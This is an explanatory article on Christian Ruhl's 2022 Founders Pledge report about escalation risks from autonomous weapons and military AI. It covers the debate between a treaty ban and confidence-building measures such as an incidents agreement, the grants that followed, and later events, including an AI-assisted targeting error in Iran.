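# Christian Ruhl's 2022 Founders Pledge report on autonomous weapons and military AI, and the grants that followed

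## What the report is and the debate it entered

In May 2022 Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, published a report by its researcher Christian Ruhl on the dangers of autonomous weapons and military artificial intelligence (AI). An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Military AI is a wider category that covers every military use of AI, including software that watches for missile launches or helps commanders decide. Ruhl argued that the gravest danger is escalation between great powers, possibly as far as nuclear war. He advised donors to pay for research on that danger and for confidence-building measures (CBMs), which are steps, short of an arms control treaty, that lower the risk of unintended conflict, such as a hotline or a rule for encounters at sea. He thought that working toward a treaty banning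 "killer robots" was a worse use of their money.

### Founders Pledge and its researcher

Founders Pledge began in 2015 as an offshoot of Founders Forum, a European network of technology entrepreneurs, according to its *Our story*. Members promise part of their wealth to charity and pay no fee to join. Founders Pledge's *Support our mission* gives the latest totals as more than 2,300 members and over $13.6 billion pledged, of which $1.9 billion has gone to charities and causes.

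Most of these people have little time to study where their money should go, so a research team does it for them. The team works from the premise, set out in Founders Pledge's *Our methodology*, that the best charities working on a problem can be 10, 100 or sometimes 1,000 times as effective as the rest. If that is even roughly right, the choice of recipient matters more than the size of the gift. The researchers look for causes that are important, neglected by other funders, and tractable, meaning that extra money could make a difference. A cause area report examines one such problem and ends with advice on what to fund. Its audience is small, as Founders Pledge advised 136 members in 2022. They followed 60% of its recommendations and gave more than $21 million to the projects it favoured.

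Ruhl joined Founders Pledge in November 2021, about six months before the report came out. He came from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs think tank, where he managed a programme on power, technology and governance. Before that he took two master's degrees at Cambridge, where, according to Founders Pledge, he wrote dissertations on early modern submarines and Cold War nuclear strategy. He went on to lead the charity's work on global catastrophic risks, which are risks, such as nuclear war, that could kill millions or billions of people. He also managed its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund (GCR Fund), which pools donations and makes grants. In June 2025 he moved to Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and Coefficient Giving's *Christian Ruhl* lists him as an associate program officer for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness.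 Founders Pledge announced his successor, the molecular biologist and former US diplomat Libbie Prescott, in *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott*.

Founders Pledge published the report on its website, with an executive summary, as *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*. On 19 May 2022, Ruhl also presented it in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (Ruhl, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. The post brought the report to readers outside the charity's membership, some of whom disputed it.

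### What counts as autonomous

One reader argued that autonomous weapons, by the usual definition, already existed and that the US military used them widely. His example was the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles and fast boats, and which can open fire without human intervention. He also mentioned the land mine, which explodes without anyone deciding that it should, and asked at what point it would become autonomous if engineers gradually improved its rules for when to go off.

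The problem of defining autonomous weapons was an old one. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* had used the Phalanx as a hard case in describing researcher Heather Roff's attempt to catalogue semi-automated weapons. The Cipher Brief pointed out that armies have fired homing munitions since the Second World War, that many countries have automated missile defences, and that no international definition of an autonomous weapon exists. Weapons have become automated gradually, much as cars have.

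Ruhl mostly agreed with the reader. He thought "automated" described many of today's systems better than "autonomous", but he put little weight on the distinction. Arguments over the meaning of autonomy had slowed the UN talks for years. He thought the useful question was what systemic risks arise as more systems become more autonomous. On this view, autonomy is a matter of degree, and a weapon can be important for international security without meeting any set threshold for autonomy.

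Whether a system has a crew is therefore a poor guide to how autonomous or dangerous it is. An uncrewed system is a vehicle or vessel with nobody aboard, and it may be autonomous or have a remote pilot. Early-warning software doesn't fire weapons, but it may still do more to start a war than an armed drone.

The reader also asked what ethical norms should govern a weapon like the Phalanx, which works in a narrow area against targets that arrive too fast for a person to judge. Ruhl said that ethics lay largely outside his report, but added that keeping a "human in the loop", so that a person must approve each attack, is a weaker safeguard than many people think. An operator with a few seconds to decide can do little more than press the button. Operators are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than they should. After seeing a system be right a hundred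 times, an operator may approve the next target without checking it carefully.

Thinking in degrees is useful to a researcher tracing how risks build up, but less useful to a lawyer, because a prohibition must define what it bans. Supporters of a prohibition had been trying to write that definition for almost a decade.

### The campaign and the UN talks

Human rights investigators and civil society groups were the first to warn publicly about autonomous weapons, according to a history of the talks by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2025). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London in April 2013. Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for campaigning against landmines, was one of its organizers. At the launch, she objected to the phrase "bloodless battlefield" as a twisting of words (Common Dreams 2013). The coalition later grew to 160 non-governmental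 organizations, according to Verdict.

Its case was chiefly humanitarian. Human Rights Watch used the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war, as the basis for its call for a pre-emptive ban. The clause protects civilians and combatants where no specific treaty does, by appealing to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The group argued that a weapon choosing its own targets without meaningful human control would violate both. This objection applies even to a single machine killing a single person, whether or not such machines make a war between nuclear powers more likely, which was Ruhl's concern.

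Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that had already restricted arms such as blinding lasers. In 2019 the convention's group of governmental experts agreed on 11 guiding principles but not on a ban. Verdict listed the United States, Russia, Britain, Israel and Australia among the opponents of a ban.

The talks have continued since Ruhl wrote, and the gap between the two remedies has narrowed a little. Confidence-building measures were on the expert group's timetable in 2023 and again in 2024, according to the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2024). The group has until the end of 2026 to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an instrument that may or may not be legally binding. According to SIPRI, one approach under discussion would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the laws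 of war and limit the rest. States still dispute which weapons belong in which tier. Fortune (2026) reported that when the UN and the Red Cross renewed their joint appeal in August 2026, they asked for bans and restrictions but not a blanket ban.

The worry about escalation predates Ruhl's report. In November 2020, the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, complained on the same forum that parts of the effective altruism movement doubted the importance of autonomous weapons. His post, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (Aguirre 2020), argued that such weapons raise the risk of escalation and nuclear war. In Founders Pledge's 2026 retrospective, *What happens when war gets automated?*, the charity's research head, Matt Lerner, recalls that Ruhl's full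 report cited Aguirre's estimate that AI could bring the cost of killing one person in war below $400. Aguirre's institute has long campaigned for a treaty, but people who share his worry about escalation can disagree about that remedy.

### The commission that opposed a ban

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress had set up to advise it, made the fullest official argument against prohibition in its final report of March 2021. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission judged that the United States could use well-tested autonomous weapons lawfully, and it gave three reasons against a global ban. First, after seven years of talks, states had not agreed on what they would be banning. Second, no one could verify compliance, because inspectors would need access at short notice to the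 code inside other countries' weapons, and no military would allow that. Third, Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so a treaty would bind only the countries that kept their word.

The first two reasons would apply to any country. The third is about American advantage, and the evidence for it is weaker. The commissioners pointed to poorly performing Russian ground robots in Syria and to Chinese exports of armed drones, but much of their case was that neither government had published anything like the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. That secrecy is a reason for suspicion, but both governments may have rules they haven't published.

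The commissioners rejected a ban but still worried about unintended escalation. They wanted the United States to declare that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same pledge from Russia and China. No one could verify this pledge either, but they thought it would help because a country that believes its rivals are holding back has less reason to build a risky system of its own. They called this a prisoner's dilemma, but it is closer to what game theorists call an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so reassurance changes nothing. The pledge can work only if each side would rather hold back as long as the others do, and much of the case for CBMs depends on the same assumption.

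The commissioners also proposed talks with Russia and China that might lead to an "international autonomous incidents agreement", an idea they took from a paper published two months before their report.

### The proposal already on the table

On 12 January 2021, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *AI and International Stability* by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre of CNAS. The paper is about strategic stability, a condition in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or to escalate a crisis. Horowitz and Scharre thought talk of an AI "arms race" was overblown, since military spending on AI was still modest, but they worried that fear of falling behind could push armed forces to field systems they had not tested properly. They also worried that machines might fight faster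 than people could manage, that autonomous systems might do something in a crisis that no commander intended, and that officers might put too much trust in automated warnings. Ruhl's executive summary, sixteen months later, lists much the same risks: speed, automation bias, accidents arising from complexity, and military competition.

The two authors discussed a range of CBMs, including public commitments to testing, marks or signals to show how autonomous a vehicle is, areas closed to autonomous systems, and human control over every nuclear launch. One measure, Track II dialogues, was already under way. These are unofficial talks between experts and former officials of rival states. Because they commit no government to anything, they are safe to hold but limited in what they can achieve.

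Their most developed idea was the International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, a set of rules between states for encounters and accidents involving autonomous military systems. It would be modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited dangerous manoeuvres by their warships. One possible rule was that autonomous ships and aircraft would never fire first. States might also tell each other before sending autonomous systems into disputed areas, and keep a hotline open for when something went wrong.

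Such rules partly avoid the commission's problem with verification, because a foreign navy can see whether a drone boat keeps its distance even though it cannot read the boat's code. A state could still cheat when the stakes were high enough. Horowitz and Scharre cited the First World War, when submarines could not follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships without exposing themselves to attack, and the rules collapsed. Agreements between the United States and China in 1998 and 2014 had not ended dangerous encounters between the two countries' ships and aircraft either. Horowitz and Scharre offered their measures as preliminary ideas for study and said they were not specifically advocating any of them. Ruhl went further and told donors that work of this kind was among the best things they could fund.

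At least one donor, Open Philanthropy, had already started funding work in this area. In September 2021 it recommended a grant of $101,187 to CNAS for a working group on confidence-building measures for military AI, listed in Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI*. Open Philanthropy said the group would bring together technical and policy experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe. Scharre's work on AI and security had received $116,744 in October 2020, under Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — AI and Security Projects*. Good Ventures' *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI and Strategic Stability* lists a larger grant, of $365,361, made in July 2021 to the Stanford center for a study of hypothetical crises.

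The three grants total about $583,000. That is little money for a problem that might end in nuclear war, which fits Ruhl's claim that the field was short of funds, though the field already had some funding. Open Philanthropy also supported Founders Pledge, with one grant in November 2021 and another, of $2.25 million over two years, in February 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2023)*. The CNAS grant was to last 18 months, so the working group still had most of a year left when Ruhl advised other donors to fund the same kind of work.

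## How the report links military AI to catastrophe

Ruhl called autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" in the executive summary of his report for Founders Pledge. He meant that, besides any harm they do directly, they raise the risk of war between great powers, nuclear war and the development of unsafe advanced AI.

If a disaster is large enough, even a small increase in its probability matters a great deal. In 2020, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute applied this reasoning to nuclear war. He assumed that a large nuclear war would kill between one and seven billion people in its first year, and quoted estimates of its likelihood over the next few decades that ranged from 0.5% to 20%. If autonomous weapons raised that likelihood by a tenth, for example from 0.5% to 0.55%, the expected death toll would rise by at least 500,000 and perhaps by 150 million.

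Aguirre then compared this with the soldiers' lives that machines might save. Suppose that N soldiers would die in a conventional war and M people in a nuclear one. Let *p* be the chance that the war turns nuclear if humans fight it, and *q* the chance if machines do. Expected deaths are N + *p*M with human soldiers and *q*M with machines, so machines cost more lives whenever *q* − *p* is greater than N/M. With 50,000 soldiers and a billion nuclear deaths, that threshold is one in 20,000. (Aguirre gave the difference in deaths as the equivalent of (*q* − *p*)(M − N), which is a slip, but correcting it hardly affects his conclusion.)

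Even a very small increase in risk would therefore outweigh the soldiers' lives saved. But nobody knows *p* or *q*, and if machines made escalation slightly less likely, the same calculation would favour using them. Ruhl's case depends on the reasons for thinking that machines increase the risk.

Ruhl linked military AI to catastrophe through speed, automation bias, complexity and military competition. His diagram, "The Autonomous Risk Landscape", marks "flashy" problems in orange, "boring" but neglected ones in light green, and global catastrophes and threats to human survival in dark green. "Flashy" and "boring" describe how much attention a problem attracts, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is. Killer robots feature in the popular imagination, Ruhl wrote, while the few people who study automation bias or strategic stability receive less funding. A donor's money should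 achieve more on the boring problems, provided that they really can lead to the catastrophes.

### Faster decisions

When an attack moves faster than people can respond, a government has a reason to let machines respond instead. If its rival does the same, each side's machines can trigger a response from the other's, and the fighting may spread before any leader understands what is happening. Writers on the subject call this a "flash war", after the stock market's flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes.

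Speed can also affect leaders who leave every decision to humans. In a book chapter written soon after Ruhl's report, Matthijs Maas, Kayla Matteucci and Di Cooke of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge point out that a government may rush a decision because it believes its rival's AI has shortened the time available. That belief could be wrong, and the rival might not have deployed the system at all.

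One reader of Ruhl's report doubted that any of this applied to nuclear missiles. Their flight time limits how fast a nuclear war can go, and a country under attack gains little by retaliating before it has to and risks acting on a false alarm. The reader expected flash wars in cyberspace or at short range instead. Ruhl accepted the distinction but answered that a fast war could set off a slow one. A cyberattack might spread to the computers that control a country's nuclear weapons, and that country might think a first strike was being prepared. He conceded he should have explained this in the report.

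All of this is reasoning from analogy. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) has since warned that people could end up watching an escalation they started and cannot control, but no war between states is yet known to have begun or spread this way.

### Automation bias

Automation bias could lead people to act on a machine's error. For example, an early-warning system could mistake something harmless for an attack, an officer who has learned to trust the system could pass the warning on, and a leader with minutes to decide could order retaliation. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov stopped such a sequence when he judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

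The psychological step has some experimental support. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues cite two experiments on human-robot interaction by Colin Holbrook and colleagues. These found that people trusted an AI's recommendations too much when deciding whether to kill. No lives were at stake, so the experiments are only a rough guide to how trained officers would behave in a nuclear crisis.

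The reader who had questioned flash wars drew the opposite lesson from Petrov's case. He or she argued that if the Soviet system had been able to check its satellites against more and better sensors, it would never have raised the alarm, and nobody would have needed to overrule it. Ruhl agreed that AI could make early warning more reliable and give leaders more time, but he did not think this would happen by itself, and he asked how a country could know its adversaries were taking the same care. Whether adding machines makes nuclear war more likely therefore depends on how often they are wrong, as well as on people's tendency to trust them too much.

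### Complexity and accidents

A complicated system can fail even when each part works as designed. Maas and colleagues draw on normal accident theory, which holds that some chain of small failures will eventually get past such a system's safeguards. Adding an automated safeguard can increase the risk, because operators then understand the system less well and may watch it less closely.

Machine learning models are also brittle, meaning that their performance can drop sharply in conditions that differ from their training, even when the difference looks trivial to a person. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon that its makers have tested only in temperate parts of Europe and that performs badly in the tropics. They also imagine an armed machine patrolling a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire.

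Aguirre thought better technology would make the problem worse. Commanders want to know what their weapon will do, but an enemy's machines can exploit any weapon whose behaviour they can predict. Armies will therefore want weapons that are hard to predict. When two such weapons meet, they may react to each other in ways that neither side foresaw and too quickly for anyone to intervene.

Researchers have thoroughly documented brittleness in civilian AI, and nuclear forces have a long history of accidents and false alarms. In 1979, a training tape made American computers report a Soviet attack. The step from accident to nuclear war remains hypothetical, because people recognized every false alarm in time. Ruhl worries that they might not in a faster, more automated system.

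### Competition

Horowitz and Scharre had already warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to field untested systems. Once one government hurries, its rivals do too, and each side sees the other's haste as proof that being careful is too risky. Ruhl was concerned that the same could happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work. States that saw AGI as a decisive weapon might rush to develop it in secret and fail to keep it under control.

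States are building military AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list 26 systems from nine countries, and armed forces have deployed 14 of the systems. It is harder to show that competition has made anyone skimp on testing. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a review after a substantial update to a model, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that it does not define "substantial". They add that critics, including some in the defence industry, fear that weapons will reach the field without rigorous review. Unsafe weapons might get through these gaps, but the paper does not identify any that did so because of a race.

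The further step to unsafe AGI is extrapolation. In the 2026 Founders Pledge retrospective, Matt Lerner mentions a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which does not allow its AI to kill without a human in the loop. The dispute is consistent with the idea that military demand puts pressure on a developer's safety rules, but a single case is weak evidence for a general race to the bottom.

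### Drone swarms and nuclear weapons

Autonomous weapons might also cause a catastrophe directly, if someone released enough of them. Maas and colleagues considered whether such weapons could kill at least one million people across several regions of the world within a few years at most, and concluded that drone swarms were unlikely to do so soon.

Their reasons were mostly about cost and production. Aguirre had estimated that killing 100,000 people with small drones would cost $40 million. Maas and colleagues compared this with estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a single North Korean nuclear warhead, and judged that swarms would not be much cheaper for states than the weapons they already had. Attack drones were also scarce. In 2019 the defence publisher Jane's expected the world to buy only 2,000 over the following decade. The civilian market was far larger, at about five million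 drones in 2020, so Maas and colleagues accepted that a swarm able to kill a million people could become feasible if civilian drone factories switched to making weapons.

The argument from scarcity has become much less convincing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a count of more than 2,800 launches of one Russian drone model, the Lancet, in the war in Ukraine. Jane's was probably counting larger aircraft, but the comparison still shows how quickly a country at war can increase production. The rest of the argument is stronger, because an attacker would still have to deliver huge numbers of drones to several regions, and a state that wanted to kill on that scale could use nuclear weapons.

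Maas and colleagues thought that AI was much more dangerous in and around nuclear forces, which matches Ruhl's ranking of the problems. They were most concerned about indirect effects, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, disinformation during a crisis, and failures in the power grids and other equipment on which nuclear forces depend. They did not expect governments to hand AI the launch decision. American officials had ruled it out, and Chinese programmes did not appear to be aiming at it, although the Soviet Union had built a system called Perimeter that could launch its missiles almost automatically if it detected an attack and lost contact with the Kremlin.

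They also described a danger that arises when the technology works well. Missile submarines deter attack because an enemy cannot find them all. If cheap autonomous vessels could track the submarines, the country that owns them might fear losing them in a first strike and feel pressure to launch their missiles early. Testing and careful operators would do nothing to prevent this, although they might well reduce the risk from automation bias or accidents.

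### The case that such weapons are not especially harmful

In 2017, five years before Ruhl's report, Kyle Bogosian argued that effective altruists should not oppose autonomous weapons. Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, disputed several of the links the report relies on.

One of them was the claim that robots make war more common because governments no longer fear losing soldiers. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), by some of the researchers behind the NeurIPS paper, makes this case at length. Bogosian replied that robots are also expensive to lose. He assumed that half of the people who die in wars are civilians and that robots would spare the other half, so wars would have to become much more frequent before total deaths rose. He calculated that this would happen only if governments counted the difference between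 losing soldiers and losing machines as more than a third of the total cost of war. He thought either outcome was possible. He also noted that remotely piloted vehicles spare soldiers just as well, so the effect does not depend on autonomy.

On escalation, Bogosian granted that machines react faster than people, but he expected clashes between machines to be easier to settle. He reasoned that a country can accept payment for a wrecked machine, while the deaths of soldiers lead people to demand revenge. An incident in June 2019 gives this some support. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory attack and said that killing 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

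He was also unconvinced that an arms race in weapons would make AGI less safe, because companies and governments already had strong economic reasons to compete over AI and the best research was taking place outside the armed forces. Another forum user answered that the more important AI became to militaries, the harder it would be for states to share information and coordinate.

Bogosian's casualty model covers ordinary wars and leaves out nuclear war, which accounts for nearly all the expected deaths in Aguirre's calculation, so it barely weakens Ruhl's argument. Bogosian's point about wrecked machines is a more serious challenge, because it gives a reason to think that replacing soldiers with machines could make some crises less likely to escalate. He also assumed that armies would wait until machines were at least as good as soldiers at avoiding errors, but Ruhl's argument about competition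 implies that they might not.

### What happened to the forecasts

Lerner's retrospective revisits some of the report's predictions. The report had cited a forecast from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, on the question *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?* When predictions closed, the combined estimate of 124 forecasters was 38%. The question resolved "no" in January 2025, which does not discredit a 38% forecast. Lerner called it close and pointed to the drones in Ukraine, including early reports of one that locks on to soldiers' faces before firing. But attacks on soldiers in a battle are not assassinations in the usual sense.

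He also compared Aguirre's estimate of under $400 per death with a figure of about $1,000 for each Russian soldier killed by Ukrainian drones. Aguirre's calculation comes to exactly $400. He started with $100 for a mass-produced drone, doubled it because half of the drones would fail, and doubled it again to pay for delivery. Lerner gives no source for the $1,000. The two figures also describe different weapons, since Aguirre was imagining a future autonomous one, while humans still pilot many of Ukraine's drones. Still, the comparison suggests that Aguirre's estimate was of the right order of magnitude.

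Another forecast in the retrospective, still unresolved, concerns attacks outside military conflict. When Lerner was writing, Metaculus forecasters gave a 75% chance that autonomous weapons would kill more than 50 people in such an attack before 2035. That would be terrible, but far smaller than a global catastrophe.

### The war in Iran

According to Lerner, the report also predicted that reliance on AI would lead to catastrophically fast decisions on the battlefield. He suggests that this may already have happened in the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in November that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, had helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. But many people work on targets at the same time, so the average does not measure how long anyone spent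 checking a particular target.

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, most of them children, and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

The main account of what went wrong comes from Bloomberg, which cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. According to Erfan's (2026) summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, though the headline mentions only AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according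 to Outlook India.

Outsiders cannot yet check either version. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Many outlets have repeated Bloomberg's account, but they add no evidence because they all rely on Bloomberg's investigation.

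If the account is right, Minab is a better example of automation bias than of excessive speed. Old intelligence can mislead a slow planner too, although a slow planner has more time to notice. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, which would fit Ruhl's view that a human in the loop is a weak safeguard. But the strike took place after two governments had deliberately gone to war, so it is not a case of AI turning a crisis into a war. Nor is it a case of escalation between great powers, the danger Ruhl considered gravest.

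US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that flagged old satellite images might have prevented the strike on Minab, much as Ruhl's reader thought better sensors would have prevented the false alarm of 1983, but it would also give officers another machine to rely on.

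## Why the report favoured confidence-building measures over a ban

Ruhl wanted to know where a donor's money would do most to prevent a war between great powers. That depended on what other donors were already funding and which remedies governments were likely to accept.

### Why he thought the field was neglected

In the executive summary that Founders Pledge published, Ruhl called the field of autonomous weapons neglected, even though by 2022 it had attracted a Nobel laureate, a coalition of well over a hundred organizations and eight years of UN talks. He gave three reasons. The largest organizations worked mostly on humanitarian harm and paid little attention to strategic risks. The few researchers who did study strategic risks had even less money. And a treaty ban, the remedy most campaigners wanted, was not the most tractable one.

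Ruhl considered the field neglected partly because he thought a ban was intractable. This is an odd reason, since many people can pursue the wrong remedy, but it makes sense if only spending that could reduce the risk counts. In his view, money spent campaigning for a ban does little to prevent a nuclear war, so a donor who looked at total spending would overestimate how much others were doing. A donor who thinks a treaty is achievable should therefore find the field less neglected than he did.

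The summary gives no figures for any of this. Open Philanthropy's grants for strategic research were small, but they don't show how much more the campaign for a ban was receiving. Ruhl also wrote that the field was short of talent and had room for more funding. Those two conditions are slightly in tension, because if few people can do the work, new money may at first go to people already doing it.

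### From the risks to a remedy

Ruhl recommended that donors focus their funding on strategic risks, including the effect of autonomous systems on nuclear stability. He also recommended that they concentrate on the states most likely to develop and use such systems, possibly starting with talks between two of them, instead of trying to include every country.

Together these principles almost rule out spending money on the UN talks. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, whereas talks between the United States and China need only two governments to agree. If the main danger is nuclear war, a treaty joined by a hundred countries without nuclear weapons does very little to reduce it. A humanitarian campaigner would still value that treaty, because each new member has promised not to let machines choose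 whom to kill. Ruhl's remedy therefore follows largely from his ranking of the risks, and people who rank them differently have less reason to accept it.

Others shared Ruhl's doubts about a ban. UNIDIR (2023) called a blanket ban on AI technologies "both unfeasible and unrealistic" and turned to confidence-building instead. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) also thought that a ban on all military uses of AI was probably infeasible. But hardly anyone was asking for a ban that broad. Campaigners wanted a much narrower treaty on autonomous weapons, and Scharre and Lamberth thought that arms control might work in specific cases. They looked at past attempts and concluded that success depends partly on how useful armed forces think a weapon is, compared with how horrible it seems. A ban on small drones that hunt people has better prospects by that test than a ban on autonomous submarines.

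### The incidents agreement and its Cold War model

In their 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre had proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The proposal became a large part of Ruhl's advice. His full report gives ten pages to it and related measures, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*.

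In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, and their captains sometimes played chicken. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. An agreement the two governments signed in 1972 required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions when manoeuvring nearby, and stop aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks. The two navies also met every year to go over what had gone wrong. Neither side gave up any ships or let inspectors aboard, and both could still sail where they liked.

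Collisions became rarer and less severe. It is hard to say how much the agreement contributed, because relations between the two countries were already improving in 1972. But the annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when relations were bad again, which suggests that both navies found them useful.

The agreement did not stop deliberate collisions. In February 1988, two Soviet warships bumped the American cruiser Yorktown and the destroyer Caron in the Black Sea. The Americans had entered Soviet-claimed waters to assert a right of passage that Moscow disputed. Rules for safe manoeuvring can help captains who want to avoid a collision, but they can't settle whether a ship has the right to be there.

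Ruhl wrote that confidence-building measures have a track record of regulating militarily useful technologies. The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement supports a narrower claim, because it governed how crews behaved and did not limit what either navy built.

It also relied on captains, so rules for autonomous vessels would have to answer questions that nobody needed to ask in 1972. Founders Pledge asks whether it is enough for a drone boat to obey the ordinary international rules for preventing collisions, how countries should share what they learn from an accident involving AI, and whether autonomous systems that can carry nuclear weapons should face special limits. A government could also adopt some rules by itself, such as a promise never to fire first.

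Such rules don't have to define autonomy, a problem that had held up the UN talks for years. From a distance, nobody can tell a remotely piloted boat from an autonomous one, because the difference is in the software. Rules that cover every uncrewed vessel avoid this problem. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), which Founders Pledge later funded, takes this approach.

One gap in existing agreements is that a 2014 memorandum between the United States and China seems to leave out uncrewed vessels. Its definition of a military vessel comes from a naval code for unplanned encounters and from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires a warship to have a crew under military discipline.

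On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an uncrewed American aircraft over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it, and the aircraft was lost. Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, points out that the Russian pilot's manoeuvres would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. A new agreement would close that loophole. It might not have restrained the pilot, though, because he seems to have been harassing the aircraft on purpose, much as the Soviet captains had done to the Yorktown and the Caron.

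Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that the time is right for confidence-building measures because military AI is mature enough for governments to take seriously but still unsettled enough for rules to shape it. The article also mentions the International Civil Aviation Organization's work on model rules for uncrewed aircraft, which negotiators could build on.

### The case for a treaty

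Anthony Aguirre had argued the opposite in 2020. He shared Ruhl's worry about escalation but thought that an international agreement could substantially reduce the dangers and that "lesser measures" were unlikely to do much. Two of his reasons for wanting a treaty had little to do with accidental encounters between ships or aircraft.

One reason was the precedent that cooperation on autonomous weapons could set. Aguirre expected that governing artificial general intelligence would require rival powers to cooperate on a technology that each feared the other would get first. He doubted that they would learn to do this quickly, and civilian bodies such as the OECD, which deliberately leave out military questions, give them no practice. Autonomous weapons seemed to him the easiest place to start, because AI researchers overwhelmingly opposed an arms race in them, the public disliked them, and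 few companies were yet making money from the kinds that a treaty might prohibit.

Aguirre's other reason was the risk of mass killing. He defined a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets one person kill many people without an army's help. Swarms of small armed drones would qualify, and he thought people would be more willing to use them than nuclear weapons. An attacker could hide them in a shipping container, target a particular ethnic group and take over a city with its buildings intact.

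The treaty he had in mind was a partial ban. States would first prohibit well-defined weapons that are easy to abuse and offer major powers little military advantage, above all drones that hunt people. Automated defences against missiles would stay legal. Negotiators would work out the cases in between and agree on rules for tracking the permitted weapons, limiting their spread and keeping them under human control.

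A critic in the comments thought that swarms were much less dangerous than Aguirre feared. The critic argued that the cheapest drones could fly only about 100 metres, and that even good ones would need half an hour to spread ten kilometres from a container, by which time most people would be indoors. The point about range is now out of date, because drones costing a few hundred dollars hit targets more than ten kilometres away in the war in Ukraine. The critic's claim that hundreds of thousands of drones are beyond the means of a terrorist group has held up better.

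The critic also doubted that anyone could learn about AGI from arms control, and asked what anyone had learned from the 1997 landmine treaty. Aguirre replied that the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison. But that convention, which opened for signature in 1972, is an awkward precedent because it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The US commissioners had warned in 2021 that a ban on autonomous weapons would fail in the same way.

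Even so, Ruhl's advice doesn't address Aguirre's worry about mass killing. A hotline between navies would not stop a dictator or a militia from using a swarm against civilians. In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, Trager suggests an option between a ban and confidence-building measures, in which the major powers keep the weapons but cooperate to stop others from getting them. That suits governments that won't give up a useful technology, but it would probably be harder than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, because the parts of a small drone are much easier to buy than plutonium.

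The campaigners' humanitarian case covers policing as well as war. Human Rights Watch argues that machines would struggle to tell a peaceful protest from a violent one, so their use by police would threaten the rights to assembly and life. A confidence-building measure such as an agreement between two navies would not protect protesters from their own government.

A legal duty to keep humans in control could also avoid the trouble with definitions, because it governs how people use weapons and does not require a list of forbidden machines. Sauer, who belongs to one of the groups that founded the campaign, argues in *Stepping back from the brink* that such a duty is imperative and feasible, though difficult to agree on. Negotiators need new diplomatic language for it, and armed forces do not want to give up the advantages of autonomy.

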